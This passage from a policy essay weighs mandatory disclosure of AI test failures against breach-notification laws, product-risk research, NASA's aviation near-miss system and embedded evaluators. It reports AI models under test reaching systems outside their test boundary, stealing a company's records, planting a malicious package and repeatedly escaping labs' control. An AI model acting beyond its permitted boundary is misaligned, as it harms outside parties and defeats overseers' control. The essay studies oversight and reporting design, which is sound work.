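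Penalties are another weak point. Suppose that publicity about a failure costs a company $4 million, and that a failure it hides has a one in five chance of becoming public anyway. Hiding the failure is then cheaper on average unless exposure brings an extra penalty of more than $16 million for the concealment. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be enough to deter concealment by any big lab in this example. Mandates are most needed for companies that would make this calculation, though many others would obey the law without making it.

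### What breach-notification laws achieved

Data breach notification laws are the closest precedent with good data. In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their data, and every other US state had followed by 2018. Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that data breach disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari studied 2005 to 2017 in *More Than a Suspect* (2020) and also found that the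 laws reduced identity theft slightly.

A drop of 6% is far smaller than the one in the running example, where publicity alone cuts the probability of failure from 15.8% to 9.1%. The two aren't directly comparable, because criminals also steal identities in ways that companies can't prevent, and victims rarely know which breach exposed them. Part of the 6% may also come from people who watched their bank accounts more closely after getting a letter, rather than from companies spending more on security. A containment failure should be easier to trace to one vendor, and a few expert buyers are more likely to react than millions of consumers. Still, the estimates are a reason not to rely mainly on disclosure to improve security.

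Companies also seem to hold back the worst news when they can. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018) compares cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and others later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month when a disclosed attack became known and by about 3.6% for a withheld one. Investors may partly have been punishing concealment, but the researchers think that companies withheld the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought it about 40% likely.

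Breach laws would fit poorly when a model under test reaches systems outside the test. They require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, on the reasonable assumption that it failed to protect them. If the model steals a small company's customer records, that company may have to notify its customers and tell its regulator, within 72 hours under European data protection law, while the vendor whose network was open may not have to notify anyone.

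### Punished searchers, exposed victims and unreported near misses

*Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses how compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from investigating the risks of their products. A mandate makes better use of the information that companies already have. But a company has more reason to investigate if it is allowed to keep bad findings to itself, so voluntary disclosure can sometimes leave the public better off.

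Suppose a lab thinks a search of its old transcripts has a 30% chance of finding a leak that would otherwise stay hidden, and that publishing the leak would cost it $4 million. A duty to publish then adds $1.2 million to the expected cost of searching. Anthropic searched and published without such a duty, and then got weeks of coverage about its models' misconduct, while labs that had not searched got none.

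Lawmakers can reduce this problem by also making the search compulsory. If a vendor has to keep complete logs and review them after every job, it can't avoid a report by not looking. Lawmakers can also set a much lower penalty for a company that reports promptly than for one that an outsider exposes. Rewarding honesty by weakening outsiders' claims would be a mistake, because it would remove the larger of the two effects in the example.

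Disclosing quickly can make the first analysis less reliable. Anthropic said in September that its wish to disclose quickly had constrained its first analysis, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. But if it had waited until it was sure, outsiders would have gone another six weeks without a warning. The European code sensibly asks for a short first report and fuller ones later. The first report on a leaking test needs only the facts that help others protect themselves: the vendor, the open connection, and the dates.

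Outsiders may not want publicity. Naming an outsider before it had fixed a poorly protected site would invite attacks, and the outsider might also lose customers over a break-in that somebody else caused. A mandate should therefore require immediate private notice to the outsider and keep its name out of the public report unless it agrees. The vendor has no comparable claim to anonymity once it has fixed the flaw.

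Triggers based on harm miss failures that, by luck, did little damage, such as Mythos 5's malicious package and AISI's incident. Both are useful to other testers, and neither comes near California's threshold. According to 凤凰网, Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm. A simpler trigger would be any event in which a model under test acts on a system outside the intended boundary. That would produce many reports, given that OpenAI reportedly told California it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If every report made headlines, staff would have a strong reason to classify events as something else.

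### Confidential reports in aviation

The United States has separate reporting systems for aviation accidents and near misses. An aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the board publishes its findings. Near misses and smaller errors can be reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976.

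Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily send reports to NASA, which removes anything that identifies the people involved, publishes the lessons and warns of urgent hazards. The regulator may not use the reports to punish those who sent them, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Someone who broke a rule by accident can also avoid the penalty by showing that they filed a report within ten days. NASA's independence from the regulator matters because pilots would be much less willing to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

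A similar system for AI tests could collect cases in which a monitor stopped a model at the boundary, or an engineer found an open connection before a run. A national AI institute without enforcement powers could host it. But there are so few vendors and labs that removing names might not keep reports anonymous. A report about a 48-hour cyber evaluation for four large clients would identify Irregular to anyone in the field.

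Pilots also have a personal interest in safety that vendors lack, because they are on board when an aircraft crashes. Confidential reporting works mainly by spreading knowledge, so it suits the 2026 failures that came from ignorance, but it does not make a vendor bear an outsider's loss. A break-in to a real system should therefore be treated like an aircraft accident, with compulsory notice and a public report, even when the damage is small.

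### What outside evaluators may publish

If their contracts allow it, evaluators inside a lab can reveal failures that the lab would prefer not to disclose. Six METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions to what they publish but can't veto it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A short delay protects outsiders while somebody fixes a vulnerability, but a contract should set a maximum because an open-ended delay could recreate Google's seven weeks.

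Such access can help even before anyone publishes, because an organisation that must hand over its records has a reason to review them first. Anthropic found its fourth incident this way.

However, embedded evaluators mostly study the lab and its models, and neither arrangement gives them an obvious right to inspect another vendor's network. A lab might also treat its vendor's name as confidential and redact it, though that is the one detail other labs need. Vendors that run hacking tests, such as Irregular, have the most direct knowledge of their own leaks, but their contracts protect the client's secrets. Labs could add a contract clause allowing a vendor that discovers a leak to warn its other clients and every affected outsider immediately, without asking permission.
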